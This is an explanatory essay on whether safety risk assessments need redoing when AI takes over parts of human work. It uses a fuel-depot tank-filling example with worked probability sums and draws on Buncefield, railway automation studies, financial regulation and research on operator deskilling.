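# When AI takes over part of a human task: must the risk assessment be redone?

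## What does a risk assessment assume about the person doing the task?

A risk assessment is a study of what could go wrong in an activity and what to do about it. British law requires employers to carry one out. At a minimum, according to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, they must identify what could cause injury or illness, decide how likely it is that someone could be harmed and how seriously, and eliminate the hazard or, if that is impossible, control it. Many of the assessments now in use were written when a human did the work, and the people who wrote them took it for granted that there would be a driver, a pilot or a control-room operator.

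Organisations now hand parts of such work to artificial intelligence (AI). An organisation that does this has to decide how much of its existing risk assessment still holds. It can replace the person with the AI in the assessment and leave the rest unchanged, redo the parts that the change affects, or start again. Which option makes sense depends on what the existing assessment contains and where the person appears in it.

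At a fuel depot, for example, a control-room operator watches the level in a petrol tank while a pipeline fills it, stops the flow at the right mark, and responds if an alarm sounds because the level is too high.

### Hazard, risk and error rate

A hazard is a condition or event that can lead to harm. Risk is the chance that the harm happens, combined with how severe it would be. At the depot the obvious hazard is an overflow of petrol. In *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), HSE discusses a very similar case, where one could argue that the true hazard is the flammability of the substance and not its storage. HSE still prefers to start from the storage, because that leads assessors to things they can do, such as storing less, storing something safer or using better tanks.

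A safety measure (also called a "control", "barrier" or "protection layer") is anything that prevents a hazard from causing harm or limits the harm. The tank might have an alarm that an operator answers, a switch that closes the valve automatically, and a wall around its base, called a bund, to hold spills.

For dangerous sites, the assessment usually feeds into a safety case. The UK Ministry of Defence (MOD) defines this in *Safety Case* as a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that a system is "safe for a given application in a given operating environment". *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) traces the idea to disasters including the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. Because a safety case covers only a given application and environment, a good argument that a tank is safe with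 a trained operator at the screen does not show that it is safe without one.

Assessors account for the operator with a human error probability, the share of occasions on which they expect a person to get a given task wrong. Simon French, of Manchester Business School, dates the study of such probabilities to the 1960s and notes that analysts at first treated people like any other component. They assumed that a person could fail as a pump could, and traced the consequences through a diagram of how failures combine. Treating the operator as a component makes it look natural to replace them with something else.

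### Three places for one operator

The operator has more than one role in the assessment. *HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis* (Chambers, 2016) lists a tank operator's tasks. Some are control tasks: calculating the free space in the tank, lining up the valves, checking that the right tank is filling, watching the level and ending the transfer. The others, checking tank levels regularly and responding to alarms, reduce risk.

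While controlling the fill, the operator is a possible source of error. The Process Safety Leadership Group (2009), in *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, a set of British recommendations written after a depot explosion, shows the sum. Take a task that someone does once a week, with a human error probability of 0.01:

52 × 0.01 = 0.52 errors per year

or roughly one every two years. The figure of 0.01 is a probability per occasion. Equipment gets a different kind of number, a rate of failure per year, because a gauge can break at any time, whether or not the tank is filling.

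When the alarm sounds, the operator becomes a safety measure. HSE is explicit about this. In *Control systems* it counts an operator who has to act as part of the safety-related system, and in *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* it treats the sensor, the alarm, the operator and the equipment that the operator works as one function. The measure of interest is now the probability of failure on demand, the chance that a safety measure fails when someone needs it. For an operator in a well-designed system HSE typically assumes 1 in 10, and 1 in 100 at best, where the designers have taken exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training. Suppose every filling error would end in an overflow unless someone answered the alarm. With the 1 in 10 figure for the whole alarm response,

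0.52 × 0.1 = 0.052 overflows per year

or one in about nineteen years, provided that the two failures are independent, meaning that the first does not make the second more likely.

If dangerous hidden faults arise in a device at a rate λ and engineers test it at intervals of T, its average probability of failure on demand is about λT/2, since a fault lies undiscovered for half an interval on average. For an operator, Chambers reports, engineers generally use the human error probability in place of this quantity. Chambers questions this and asks how anyone would establish that an operator still performs as well as first estimated. HSE's review of early studies of tank overflow protection found human error probabilities that were too optimistic. Chambers, who helped to assess the studies from British fuel storage sites, adds that the teams rarely analysed the tasks in detail and sometimes worked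 from a desk, with wrong ideas of what operators did. Figures such as 0.01 and 0.1 are therefore partly conventions, more useful for comparing designs than for describing how a particular person will perform on a particular night.

The position of an alarm can also depend on assumptions about how quickly the operator notices, thinks and acts. The Process Safety Leadership Group divides the response to an alarm into four steps (observe, diagnose, plan, act), which must all be finished before the process passes the point of no return. In one of its worked examples, a tank fills at 1,200 cubic metres an hour, and the site claims that its staff can stop the flow within five minutes of the alarm. In that time, 100 cubic metres come in and raise the level by 0.2 metres, so the alarm is set 0.2 metres below the next device up.

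Finally, the operator can get hurt. Assessors multiply the frequency of an explosion by the probability that someone is in the danger area, and they may lower that probability if a worker's rounds lead elsewhere for part of the shift. But this average is misleading if the procedure for a suspected leak is to send an operator to look, because the leak then brings people towards the vapour. The Leadership Group warns that this can make the consequences worse than time-averaged figures suggest. AI could reduce this danger by using a camera and a classifier to check for leaks, so that nobody has to walk into the cloud.

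### The part that nobody wrote down

The assessment leaves out much of what operators do to keep the task safe, partly for good reason. The Leadership Group tells assessors to separate checks that a procedure requires from checks that staff make out of habit. If field operators glance at the tank levels from time to time, assessors should give no credit for it, even though it may reduce the risk somewhat. This is because nobody has to make the check, and it can stop without going through change control, the formal process for approving changes.

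As long as the site keeps its operators, the rule errs on the safe side, because the real risk is a little lower than the calculated risk. Once AI takes over the work that brought the operator past the tank, the rule errs in the other direction. The operator no longer glances at the tank, so the real risk rises, but the calculated risk stays the same because the assessment gave no credit for the glance.

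Other habits are included in the error probabilities, where they are just as hard to see. The Leadership Group counts an operator's self-checks as part of the operator's basic reliability. An error probability of 0.01 then already reflects all the ways the operator catches their own slips, and a reader can't tell from it which of those would be lost if the operator no longer did the task.

Supervisors at the Buncefield oil depot in Hertfordshire had several informal ways of running the control room. On the night of 10 December 2005, a tank was filling with petrol when its gauge stuck. The alarms that relied on the gauge stayed silent, and a separate high-level switch also failed. The petrol overflowed and the vapour exploded, injuring more than 40 people. The Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, the account by the two regulators who investigated, records that nobody had ever carried out a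 risk assessment of control-room operations. The eight supervisors each used the alarm levels in their own way. They had brought in a small alarm clock, mainly to track batches of fuel in one pipeline, and sometimes used it as an extra reminder that a tank was nearly full. The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August, and supervisors had sometimes freed it by raising it to the top and letting it settle.

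The supervisors' quick repairs kept the depot going, but they also helped to conceal how unreliable the gauge was. The repeated failures were not in the defects log, and the operations manager did not know how often the gauge failed. The improvised reminders did not stop the overflow. Even so, if the company had replaced those supervisors with software, it would have had no list of the work they had been doing. The written procedures for filling tanks were, in the Competent Authority's words, "short on detail".

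### Tasks and functions

So far the example has treated the operator as wholly present or wholly absent, but in practice AI seldom takes over a whole job. A distinction from railway research helps to explain why. *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains* (Tagiew and Balaji, 2025) distinguishes tasks, which have steps and a goal, from functions, which have inputs and outputs. Driving a train involves many tasks, but detecting an obstacle is a function that takes an image as input and reports whether there is an obstacle. Tagiew and Balaji, who want to use the driver as a reference system for judging the machine, point out that technology replaces only a limited set of the driver's cognitive functions.

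At the depot, the task is to fill a tank and stop before it overflows. Calculating the time until the tank is full from its level and flow rate is one function within that task. Developers can specify a function like that and test it against records, which is much harder to do with an open-ended goal, so they build the function. Someone still has to do the rest of the task, and at Buncefield there was a lot of it. People elsewhere controlled two of the three pipelines, and the control room had no emergency stop for them. A tank's high-level switch could shut them down automatically if it worked. Otherwise, somebody had to telephone another terminal or use a manual call point on the neighbouring site. An AI that only forecast the overflow, even perfectly, would still have needed somebody to act on the forecast.

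The distinction also affects the calculation. A human error probability belongs to a task, and Tagiew and Balaji note that one can apply it to a function only where the function corresponds to a task. If an AI misjudges the filling time once in a thousand times, that figure does not measure the same thing as the operator's 0.01, which is for the whole transfer.

AI can take over an operator's task or change it. *Artificial Intelligence and Major Accident Risk* (Ringstad, Fernandes and Ludvigsen, 2025), written at the Norwegian energy company Equinor, describes AI that intervenes by itself, for example by shutting down equipment, AI that monitors the condition of other safety measures, and AI that helps an operator diagnose the plant when alarms flood the control room. An AI that shuts down equipment may take over the operator's response. When an AI offers a diagnosis, the operator still has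 a job, but a somewhat different one that now includes deciding whether to believe the diagnosis.

### Three courses of action

Suppose the depot installs an AI to manage tank filling and leaves the alarm to a person. In tests, the AI mishandles one fill in a thousand (a made-up figure).

Under *like-for-like substitution*, the organisation puts the AI in the operator's place in the existing assessment and changes nothing else. The error probability drops from 0.01 to 0.001, so the expected filling errors fall from 0.52 to 0.052 a year. With the alarm response still at 0.1, the expected overflows fall to 0.0052 a year, or one in about 190 years. This method is quick and may be right, but it depends on every other entry keeping its old value, including the 0.1, the five minutes, the 0.2 metres and the operator's location.

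*Partial reassessment* keeps the list of hazards, the analysis of the bund and the automatic switch, and everything else the change doesn't affect. The organisation redoes the entries that involve the operator. It has to establish who now observes the alarm, who diagnoses it, and whether someone who no longer fills the tanks needs more than five minutes to work out what has happened. If they do, the alarm has to be placed lower on the wall to give them more time. It is hard to know how much to redo, because someone has to decide which entries the change affects before anyone has analysed it.

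A *full reassessment* means that the organisation defines the system anew, including the AI, the people who remain and the terminal at the other end of the telephone, and asks again what could go wrong. It may consult the old assessment but does not assume it is still right. This approach is the most likely to find hazards that the old assessment missed. For example, shutting a valve too abruptly can send a pressure surge back along the pipework, and an AI with authority over the valves might do this more often, or faster, than any operator did. Full reassessment is also the most expensive approach, and much of the money may go on confirming what the organisation already knew about the bund.

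Buncefield involved no AI, but it shows why a swap needs some checking. In 2004 contractors fitted the tank with a new high-level switch. The switch needed a padlock to hold its test lever in the working position, but the installers seem to have thought the padlock was an anti-tamper device and left it off. The Competent Authority concluded that the site should have put the replacement through a formal process, with an engineering assessment and a review of which procedures, such as testing, had to change. That amounts to a partial reassessment, even though the site was only replacing one switch with another.

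The disagreement is mostly about whether the default should be to keep the old assessment or start again, and who has to justify departing from that default. Ringstad and colleagues want to add AI to the standard methods as one more element, so that assessments are "not performed from scratch", although they grant that a system that keeps learning may not maintain the performance it had when it qualified. On their view, anyone who wants to start again has to identify something in the old assessment that AI has made invalid. Many human factors researchers, who study how people and equipment work together, instead presume that the change has altered the work, so the organisation has to show that each part of the old assessment it keeps is still valid. When a new AI system has little operating history, it is hard to show either that the old assessment is still valid or that AI has invalidated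 part of it, so the outcome depends on the default.

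## What is the case for fitting AI into the existing assessment?

Equinor's industry already does a great deal of risk assessment. Norwegian law requires oil and gas companies to establish and maintain safety measures against major accidents, and each installation defines its own. Ringstad and colleagues do not want assessments of AI to start from scratch. They would add the AI to the existing safety measures, which include valves and people, and judge it by the same principles the company applies to those.

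Ringstad and colleagues also criticize the alternatives. They argue that some approaches to AI risk only test how well a model predicts under laboratory-like conditions, which leaves out the equipment and routines it will be used with. They consider others so comprehensive that a company would struggle to comply, and describe the framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology as a vast matrix with hundreds of entries. The European Union's AI Act sorts AI systems by risk, but they think "risk" there refers to threats to human and societal values, which is not what a plant engineer means by the word. An oil company that replaced its existing assessment with one of these schemes might understand its explosion risk less well than before.

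### The bow-tie

Equinor's model is a bow-tie, a diagram with one unwanted event in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. For the depot, the event could be petrol escaping from a tank. The assessor draws the safety measures that should prevent the event, such as the automatic switch and the alarm with its operator, between the causes and the event. The measures that limit the harm, such as the bund, go between the event and the consequences.

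Ringstad and colleagues build each measure from technical elements (engineered systems) and operational elements (safety-critical tasks that people perform). The two usually work together. At the depot, answering the alarm is an operational element, and the valve that the operator then closes is a technical one. An AI that shuts down equipment by itself becomes a technical element. An AI that monitors other safety measures or advises an operator is a "performance shaping factor", which is what analysts of human error call influences such as fatigue or a badly designed screen.

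The AI's place in the diagram determines what the assessor has to find out. If the AI shuts the valve, the assessor needs its probability of failure on demand and has to check that the AI is independent of the other measures. If the AI only offers a diagnosis, the operator's task stays in the diagram, and the assessor asks whether the advice makes an error more or less likely. Ringstad and colleagues list over-reliance on the AI, distrust that leads people to reject it, and loss of skill among the ways it could make things worse. They also note that a model may have learned from plenty of data on normal operation but very little on the incidents in which a safety measure has to work.

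The paper gives no numbers or worked case, and says that the practical tools still need developing. Its three roles all concern safety measures, so they don't cover the depot's new AI, which fills the tank. That makes the AI a possible cause of an overflow, and causes belong at the far left of the bow-tie.

### Measures that work whatever the cause

*"State of the art" for responsible use of artificial intelligence* (Markussen, van der Meulen and colleagues, 2024) is a report by the certification company DNV for Havtil, Norway's petroleum safety regulator. It predicts that the industry will go on managing safety through layers of barriers, on the principle that failures will happen however good the design. If an AI brings a process into an unsafe state, people can override it, a separate safety function can shut the process down, or restrictions on the operation can make a dangerous incident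 less likely.

The best argument for keeping the old assessment is probably that much of it still applies when an AI controls the valve. The switch at the top of the tank trips when the petrol reaches a certain height, whether a tired operator or a faulty model let it get there. The petrol is just as flammable, the tank still fills at 1,200 cubic metres an hour, and the bund holds as much as it did. An organisation that redid this work would mostly be paying for the same figures.

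The argument holds only if something can detect the unsafe state without relying on the software that caused it, a condition Markussen and colleagues stress. A level switch with its own sensor can do this, but a person may not be able to. There may be no alarm when an AI meets a situation outside its training, so the operator has to realise from other information that something is wrong, and the bad data that misled the AI may also be on the operator's screen. Markussen and colleagues consider deep insight into the process more important for this job than insight into how the AI works. They add that more automation often makes independent detection harder, with or without AI. The old safety measures are therefore much more reassuring for a tank, where a single level separates safe from unsafe, than for an operation where no single measurement does.

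The separation between control and safety also means that AI is likely to appear in control first. Norwegian requirements for control software are not particularly strict, because a separate safety function should catch its mistakes. The standards for safety functions are very strict, and Markussen and colleagues do not expect AI there in the near future. But a company that uses AI for control under the looser rules should check how often it will trigger the safety function. A switch that fails once in a hundred demands may be good enough if it is needed once a decade, but not if it is needed every week.

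### Decades of accidents

Existing assessments also contain lessons from an industry's accidents. Few people designing a tank-filling system from scratch would think of a missing padlock on a test lever unless they had read about Buncefield. Shared standards preserve some of this knowledge. Markussen and colleagues explain that most petroleum companies follow these standards because a company that departs from them has to show that its approach is at least as good. When they wrote, in December 2024, the industry had no standard specifically for the safe use of AI, so a company starting a new assessment from scratch would have had little to build on.

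This argument is a good reason to keep old records, but a weaker reason to avoid a full reassessment, which can still draw on the old assessment. The experience is also uneven, because decades of accidents with human operators have taught the industry a lot about petrol and people but very little about how an AI fails.

### The driverless train

Between 2022 and March 2025, a consortium led by Siemens in the German project safe.trAIn studied how to show that an AI can safely detect obstacles ahead of a driverless regional train. The testing company TÜV Rheinland InterTraffic worked out safety requirements and carried out trial assessments of the safety evidence. In the company's final report on the project, *Partnerspezifischer Schlussbericht Verbundprojekt safe.trAIn*, Röhrig and Walter (2025) conclude that two central railway standards apply to AI in principle, provided that somebody extends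 them or interprets them for the case at hand. These are EN 50126, on specifying and demonstrating the reliability and safety of railway systems, and EN 50129, on the safety case for electronic signalling systems. The outcome was uncertain because the use of AI on railways was highly controversial when the project began, and a newer software standard, EN 50716, advised against it for safety-critical purposes.

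The project also had limitations. Its safety evidence relied heavily on tests, which can represent real operation only to a limited extent for something as complex as an AI. The assessors could only partly explain the AI's behaviour, and some of the tools for checking it were not well enough qualified. The obstacle detector performed too poorly in the tests for its intended use.

That last result supports the old approach, since assessors working largely from existing standards could tell that this AI was not good enough. It is less clear that they could have shown a good detector to be safe. Röhrig and Walter want specific additions to the standards, such as sections on assessing the uncertainties of AI, and they think the project's approach can be applied immediately only to a limited extent.

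### How much of the difficulty comes from AI?

Driverless trains already run in closed systems such as metros, but Röhrig and Walter note that open regional lines still have no established substitute for the driver. The difficulty may therefore come more from the open line than from the AI.

In *What's Really Different with AI?*, Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025), from the Technical University of Braunschweig and companies including Mercedes-Benz and Deutsche Bahn's regional railway, make a similar argument for road vehicles. An automated vehicle in ordinary traffic will meet situations its developers did not foresee, even if they wrote every rule by hand. Nolte and colleagues reserve the label "AI-specific" for a shorter list of problems: engineers cannot follow how a model with up to trillions of parameters arrives at its output, a slight change in the input can change the output a lot,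 and developers have to argue that their training data covers what the vehicle will meet.

They use a made-up example to show how they would keep the two apart. An automated car approaches a row of parked vehicles, and a pedestrian is about to step out from between them.

1. The analysts describe the danger as behaviour: the car stays in its lane at a speed that leaves no time to brake, and hits the pedestrian.
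2. They look for the reason and find that nobody specified that parked vehicles create hidden areas where a pedestrian might be.
3. They add hidden areas to the specification, and require the car to be able to respond to people it cannot yet see.
4. Only now do they consider AI. If the car perceives and decides by machine learning, its training data must include labelled examples of hidden areas.

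The first three steps would be the same for a car without any AI. Nolte and colleagues recommend doing as much of the analysis as possible without assuming a particular technology, and then adding the AI-specific part. ISO/PAS 8800, an international specification on AI safety in road vehicles, also assumes that developers have already analysed the safety of the whole system, but it gives little guidance on connecting that analysis to the AI-specific one.

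This is convincing advice on the order of work, but it may not help to preserve an old assessment. Someone assessing a delivery van with a human driver had little reason to write down that parked cars can hide pedestrians, because drivers know that. The technology-neutral analysis may therefore never have existed. An organisation that follows Nolte and colleagues could end up doing much of a full reassessment, though with familiar methods. A fuel depot should need less new analysis, since fewer unforeseen things happen to a tank than to a car.

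### Old rules in finance

Britain's financial regulator has also kept its existing framework, although it is concerned with harm to people's money. In October 2026 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published *AI in financial services* (2026), which gives examples of good and poor practice. The examples add no new requirements, according to Mercer's *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026). They cover matters such as testing results across groups of customers, assigning responsibility and preparing for disruptions. A firm remains responsible for an AI service even if it buys the service from another company. In November the FCA reminded firms that use AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence, that the obligations stay with the business and its senior managers, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026).

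The FCA can keep its rules because they mostly concern the outcome that a firm owes its customers and who answers for it. Such a rule contains no estimate of how often a clerk makes mistakes, so it doesn't go out of date when the clerk leaves. The firm's evidence that it complies with the rule may well go out of date, and then the firm has to test again. (Some safety laws instead make a new assessment depend on how significant the change is.)

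Firms welcomed the decision not to write AI-specific regulation but found it hard to work out what the existing framework meant for new and untested uses, as the law firm Latham & Watkins explains in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026). In Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026), Rundle complains that the FCA's examples do little to clarify what the regulator expects.

The existing framework may also have gaps. The Mills Review, which the FCA launched to study AI in retail finance, called the British framework a "credible foundation" but warned that mismatches could emerge as AI becomes more autonomous. The law firm HSF Kramer highlights the review's concern about many firms depending on the same AI, a risk that supervision of individual firms does not cover. The FCA is still working out how an AI agent should identify itself and act with a customer's authority, and Mercer reports no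 deadline for this work.

### Keeping the method or keeping the numbers

An assessor can include an AI in a bow-tie diagram as easily as a pump, and can extend a railway standard to cover AI. All this supports reusing existing methods, but gives much less support to reusing the ratings that assessors reached when they applied those methods to a human.

The depot's calculation contains both. A fault tree, which traces an accident back to the combinations of failures that could cause it, would show an overflow when a filling error coincides with a failed alarm response. That is as true of the AI as of the operator, and so is the rule for multiplying independent probabilities. But the 0.1 for the alarm response was a rating for someone who had been filling the tank. Suppose that this person now watches an AI fill it and fails to respond to three alarms in ten (another made-up figure). With the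 AI's 0.052 filling errors a year,

0.052 × 0.3 = 0.0156 overflows per year

or one in about 64 years, where like-for-like substitution gave one in about 190. The fault tree is the same in both calculations.

Ringstad and colleagues distinguish between the two kinds of reuse. They want assessors to consider how AI affects people's tasks, for better or worse, so they propose a partial reassessment. An organisation that cites them to defend a straight swap has misread them.

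A bow-tie diagram starts from an event someone has already chosen. An existing diagram for an overflow will not show a pressure surge caused by the AI shutting a valve too abruptly. The assessor has to find that event by other means, perhaps with a hazard-analysis method adapted for the purpose.

A harder problem is that some AI systems keep changing after they qualify. Ringstad and colleagues call this perhaps the most important difficulty for their approach. Markussen and colleagues raise a related worry, that some AI systems give different results when someone repeats a test with the same inputs. This variation alone does not necessarily rule out the old methods, because people vary too, and human error probabilities are a way to account for that. But an assessor needs an error rate that stays roughly the same after the tests end.

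Even a stable rate takes a lot of testing to establish. To be 95% confident that an AI mishandles fewer than one fill in a thousand, the depot would need about 3,000 fills in a row without an error, because a worse system would get through that many less than 5% of the time:

0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

At one fill a week, this would take about 58 years. The depot would have to use simulations or old records instead, and the records will mostly cover ordinary nights. If the AI changes during that time, the early fills are evidence only about the earlier version.

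Ringstad and colleagues leave this problem outside their paper's scope, apart from calling for controlled introduction and for qualification throughout the system's life. Nolte and colleagues likewise consider only systems that finish training before they go into use. A depot could meet that condition by freezing the model between updates and testing each new version. But even a frozen model can become less accurate if the site's fuels, gauges or flow rates come to differ from those in its training data.

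## Why do human factors researchers reject simple substitution?

Even if a depot keeps its AI unchanged between updates, the operator will change. Someone who used to fill tanks every week and now watches software do it will gradually lose some skills and pick up new habits, so the old figure of 0.1 for the alarm response may not stay accurate. Human factors researchers have made this objection to like-for-like substitution for decades, at first about autopilots and chemical plants.

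### A list from 1951

In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts edited an American report on air navigation and traffic control, in which he and nine co-authors asked how to divide work between people and machines. The report contained eleven statements that researchers now call the Fitts list. According to the list, people were better at detecting faint sights and sounds, recognising patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts after a long time, reasoning from examples and exercising judgment. Machines were better at responding quickly and applying force smoothly, repeating routine tasks, storing information briefly and then erasing it, calculating, and doing many things at once.

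Taken literally, the list means that designers should automate whatever machines do better and leave the rest to people. Like-for-like substitution applies the same reasoning to a risk assessment. The AI fills the tanks because it makes fewer mistakes, and the operator remains responsible for the alarm.

De Winter and Dodou (2011) point out in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* that the 1951 report by Fitts and his co-authors already urged "great caution" in assuming that people can monitor complex machines and take over when the machines break down. The report also warned that a pilot who relies too much on the autopilot may lose some skill in manual flying. Later critics of the Fitts list built much of their case on these two problems.

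### The work that is left over

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), written mainly about process plants, is the classic account of what happens to the operator. Designers who consider the operator unreliable automate everything they can and leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. Usually those tasks are watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

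Watching an automated process is hard. After about half an hour, even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display where very little happens. An alarm can alert them to problems, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Some plants make operators keep a log so that they pay attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The operator may also be unable to tell whether the computer is right. If the company installed it because it decides faster and takes more into account than a person can, nobody can check its decisions as it makes them. Automatic control can even hide a fault by compensating for it until the process is beyond control.

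Operators also lose skills they don't use. Experienced operators can bring a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while inexperienced ones overshoot and have to correct themselves. Bainbridge argues that a formerly experienced operator who has only monitored for a long time may be inexperienced again. Operators also learn how a plant behaves by running it, and classroom teaching is a poor substitute. Bainbridge reports a concern that the automated plants of the time were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. If the depot tests its alarm response in the AI's first year, the people tested will have recently filled tanks themselves, so the result may overstate how well operators will respond in later years.

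When something goes wrong, an operator who has only been monitoring has to take over without preparation. Manual operators would sometimes come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. In the depot example, the operator has five minutes to stop the flow. The process is probably also behaving oddly, so the operator needs more skill and a lighter workload than usual.

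The depot's own figures show how little practice a good AI leaves. With 0.52 filling errors a year, an operator had to rescue a bad fill about once every two years. With the AI's 0.052,

1 / 0.052 ≈ 19 years between rescues

An operator might have to take over from the automation twice in a career. Bainbridge suggests a period of manual control in each shift or, failing that, practice on a simulator, but trainers can't simulate a fault that nobody has thought of. The most successful automated systems may therefore need the most spending on operator training, a cost that the idea of simple substitution leaves out.

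Bainbridge's paper is a short argument based on earlier studies, with no new experiment, so an assessor can't use it to estimate how much worse the operator will get. It also applies less to a petrol tank than to an aircraft. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, Bainbridge advises doing it automatically, and a level switch can do that without relying on an operator to stay in practice.

### Why the parts don't add up

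Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra*, object to comparing people with machines task by task. ("MABA-MABA", from "men are better at, machines are better at", is a nickname for lists like Fitts's.) They argue that automation changes how people work and forces them to adapt their skills and routines, while such lists treat it as only shifting an amount of work from one column to the other. They also deny that people and computers have fixed strengths and weaknesses that a designer can add up. In their view, designers should instead ask how to make people and computers work well together.

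*The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) retells an example from heart surgery. When hospitals brought in new technology to monitor patients on bypass, anaesthetic teams could not follow rapid changes in blood pressure without first rearranging the system. Before each operation, staff plugged in the cables, labelled the channels, zeroed the sensors and moved the readings they needed into a particular window. They came to call this the "normal" screen. The new technology had created a job that had to be done correctly every time, and comparing the old monitor with the new one would not have revealed it.

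At the depot, the dispute is over whether the operator's failure rate on the alarm stays at 0.1. Dekker and Woods would expect it to change because the AI is there. How much this matters depends on how much better the AI is than the operator was. The old assessment gave 0.052 overflows a year. If the AI makes a tenth as many filling errors, then even an operator who never answers the alarm leaves the depot no worse off than before:

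0.052 × 1 = 0.052 overflows per year

Now suppose that the AI only halves the filling errors, to 0.26 a year. The whole benefit disappears if the operator's failure rate on the alarm doubles from 0.1 to 0.2:

0.26 × 0.2 = 0.052 overflows per year

So the objection is most serious when the AI is only a modest improvement on the person. When the AI is far better, the swap may still be worthwhile, but the organisation will overestimate how much safer it has become. (Both sums leave out any new hazards that the AI brings with it.)

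### In defence of the list

De Winter and Dodou think the critics have been unfair. They regard the Fitts list as a scientific theory about which tasks people automate, not as a set of instructions for engineers, and they judge it by six criteria, including plausibility, simplicity and how well it describes real systems. On the whole, designers do give routine work to machines and leave people to diagnose, plan and improvise. The list leaves out fatigue, motivation and much else, but de Winter and Dodou reply that no useful theory includes everything, and they call the list an adequate approximation. They also complain that theories about how people and machines complement each other give no guidance on whether to automate a given function, and are hard to prove wrong.

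That complaint is fair, because an assessor can't put "make them get along together" into a fault tree. But the defence only covers the choice of which tasks to automate, and a risk assessment also has to estimate how well people will do the remaining tasks. De Winter and Dodou largely agree with the critics on this point. They accept that automation changes human work, often in ways its designers did not expect, and that the list does not model this. An organisation could reasonably use the list to decide what to give the AI, but that would not justify keeping the old figure of 0.1 for the operator.

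Machines have also improved so much that, as De Winter and Dodou concede, some of the list's eleven statements may no longer hold. By 1962 Fitts himself was calling the list "trivial and somewhat misleading".

### Drivers who stop driving

Railways have a standard scale of automation for this kind of change, which the European Union's railway agency explains by who is on board (ERA, 2022). At the second grade, software controls the speed while a driver in the cab watches the instruments and the track. At the third, there is no driver in the cab, only an attendant on the train, and at the fourth there are no staff on board. The software does not have to use AI, but it turns the driver into a monitor just as an AI would.

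A European research project studied the move from manual driving to the second grade of automation. For the Swedish part, Dressler, Holmgren and colleagues (*ATO Human Factors Impact Assessment Analysis Report*, 2026) listed what drivers and onboard staff do now and used earlier research to predict what would change. They expected drivers to make fewer decisions but carry more responsibility for the critical ones. They also expected boredom, fatigue, fading skills, slower reactions to failures, and confusion about whether the train was in automatic or manual mode. This was a desk study supported by some observation of current work, and its predictions still need checking with experts or in the field. It adds little independent evidence because it draws on the same body of research that Bainbridge helped start.

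The Dutch part put 26 people in a simulator: seven train drivers, thirteen traffic controllers, who set routes, and six network controllers, who replan and cancel trains. The teams dealt with a set of delays and then a larger disruption under current conditions. After lunch they repeated both with every train driving itself under supervision. After each session, participants rated their workload on a seven-point scale. The averages were:

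| | Delays, current | Delays, automatic | Disruption, current | Disruption, automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train drivers | 3.3 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Traffic controllers | 2.8 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| Network controllers | 2.2 | 3.3 | 3.5 | 4.0 |

The drivers' workload ratings hardly changed, but the controllers' rose, and the increase was statistically significant for the delays though not for the disruption. Traffic controllers normally sort out delays locally, but the automatic trains followed the planned times, so network controllers had to change the plan itself. Both groups of controllers found the arrangement unacceptable for real operations. An assessor who redid only the entries about the driver would have missed the people whose workload changed most.

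The study has several weaknesses. The system was immature, the simulator had faults, and many of the controllers didn't know the area, which may all have raised the ratings. But participants said the automatic sessions were easier because they had already worked through the same scenarios that morning, so the ratings might otherwise have risen further. Only three drivers rated the automatic session with delays. Most importantly, the simulator could not stage an emergency, so the study can't show whether a driver would have taken over in time, which was Bainbridge's main worry. The drivers named boredom, reduced attention and loss of skill among the risks.

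In *On Track*, Brandenburger and Naumann (2019) of the German Aerospace Center report more direct evidence from a series of experiments on the same change. Their group found unfavourable effects on drivers' workload, fatigue and performance. Naumann and Thomas-Friedrich recommend that drivers alternate between monitoring and manual driving during a shift, much as Bainbridge recommended for process operators.

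The group also proposes a different role for staff who supervise driverless trains from a control room, in which they deal with problems on several trains. They could be better occupied than a driver who watches one train drive itself. If problems are rare, though, they may also spend most of their time watching screens, with the same danger of drowsiness. An assessor therefore can't predict the effect on staff from the grade of automation alone, and has to find out what they will be doing for most of a shift.

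### Doctors without their AI

The best-known evidence on AI and loss of skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, partly to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the video. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how doctors who regularly used such a system performed without it.

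A study at four Polish centres compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after. The review *Augmentation or erosion* reports that the 19 doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648), a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, according to The Hospitalist. A hospital that kept using the old figure for its doctors' detection rate without AI would have overestimated that rate by about a quarter.

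But Budzyń and colleagues did not run a randomised trial, so the season or a different mix of patients could explain some of the fall. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggested workload as another possible cause (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025). The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI was introduced.

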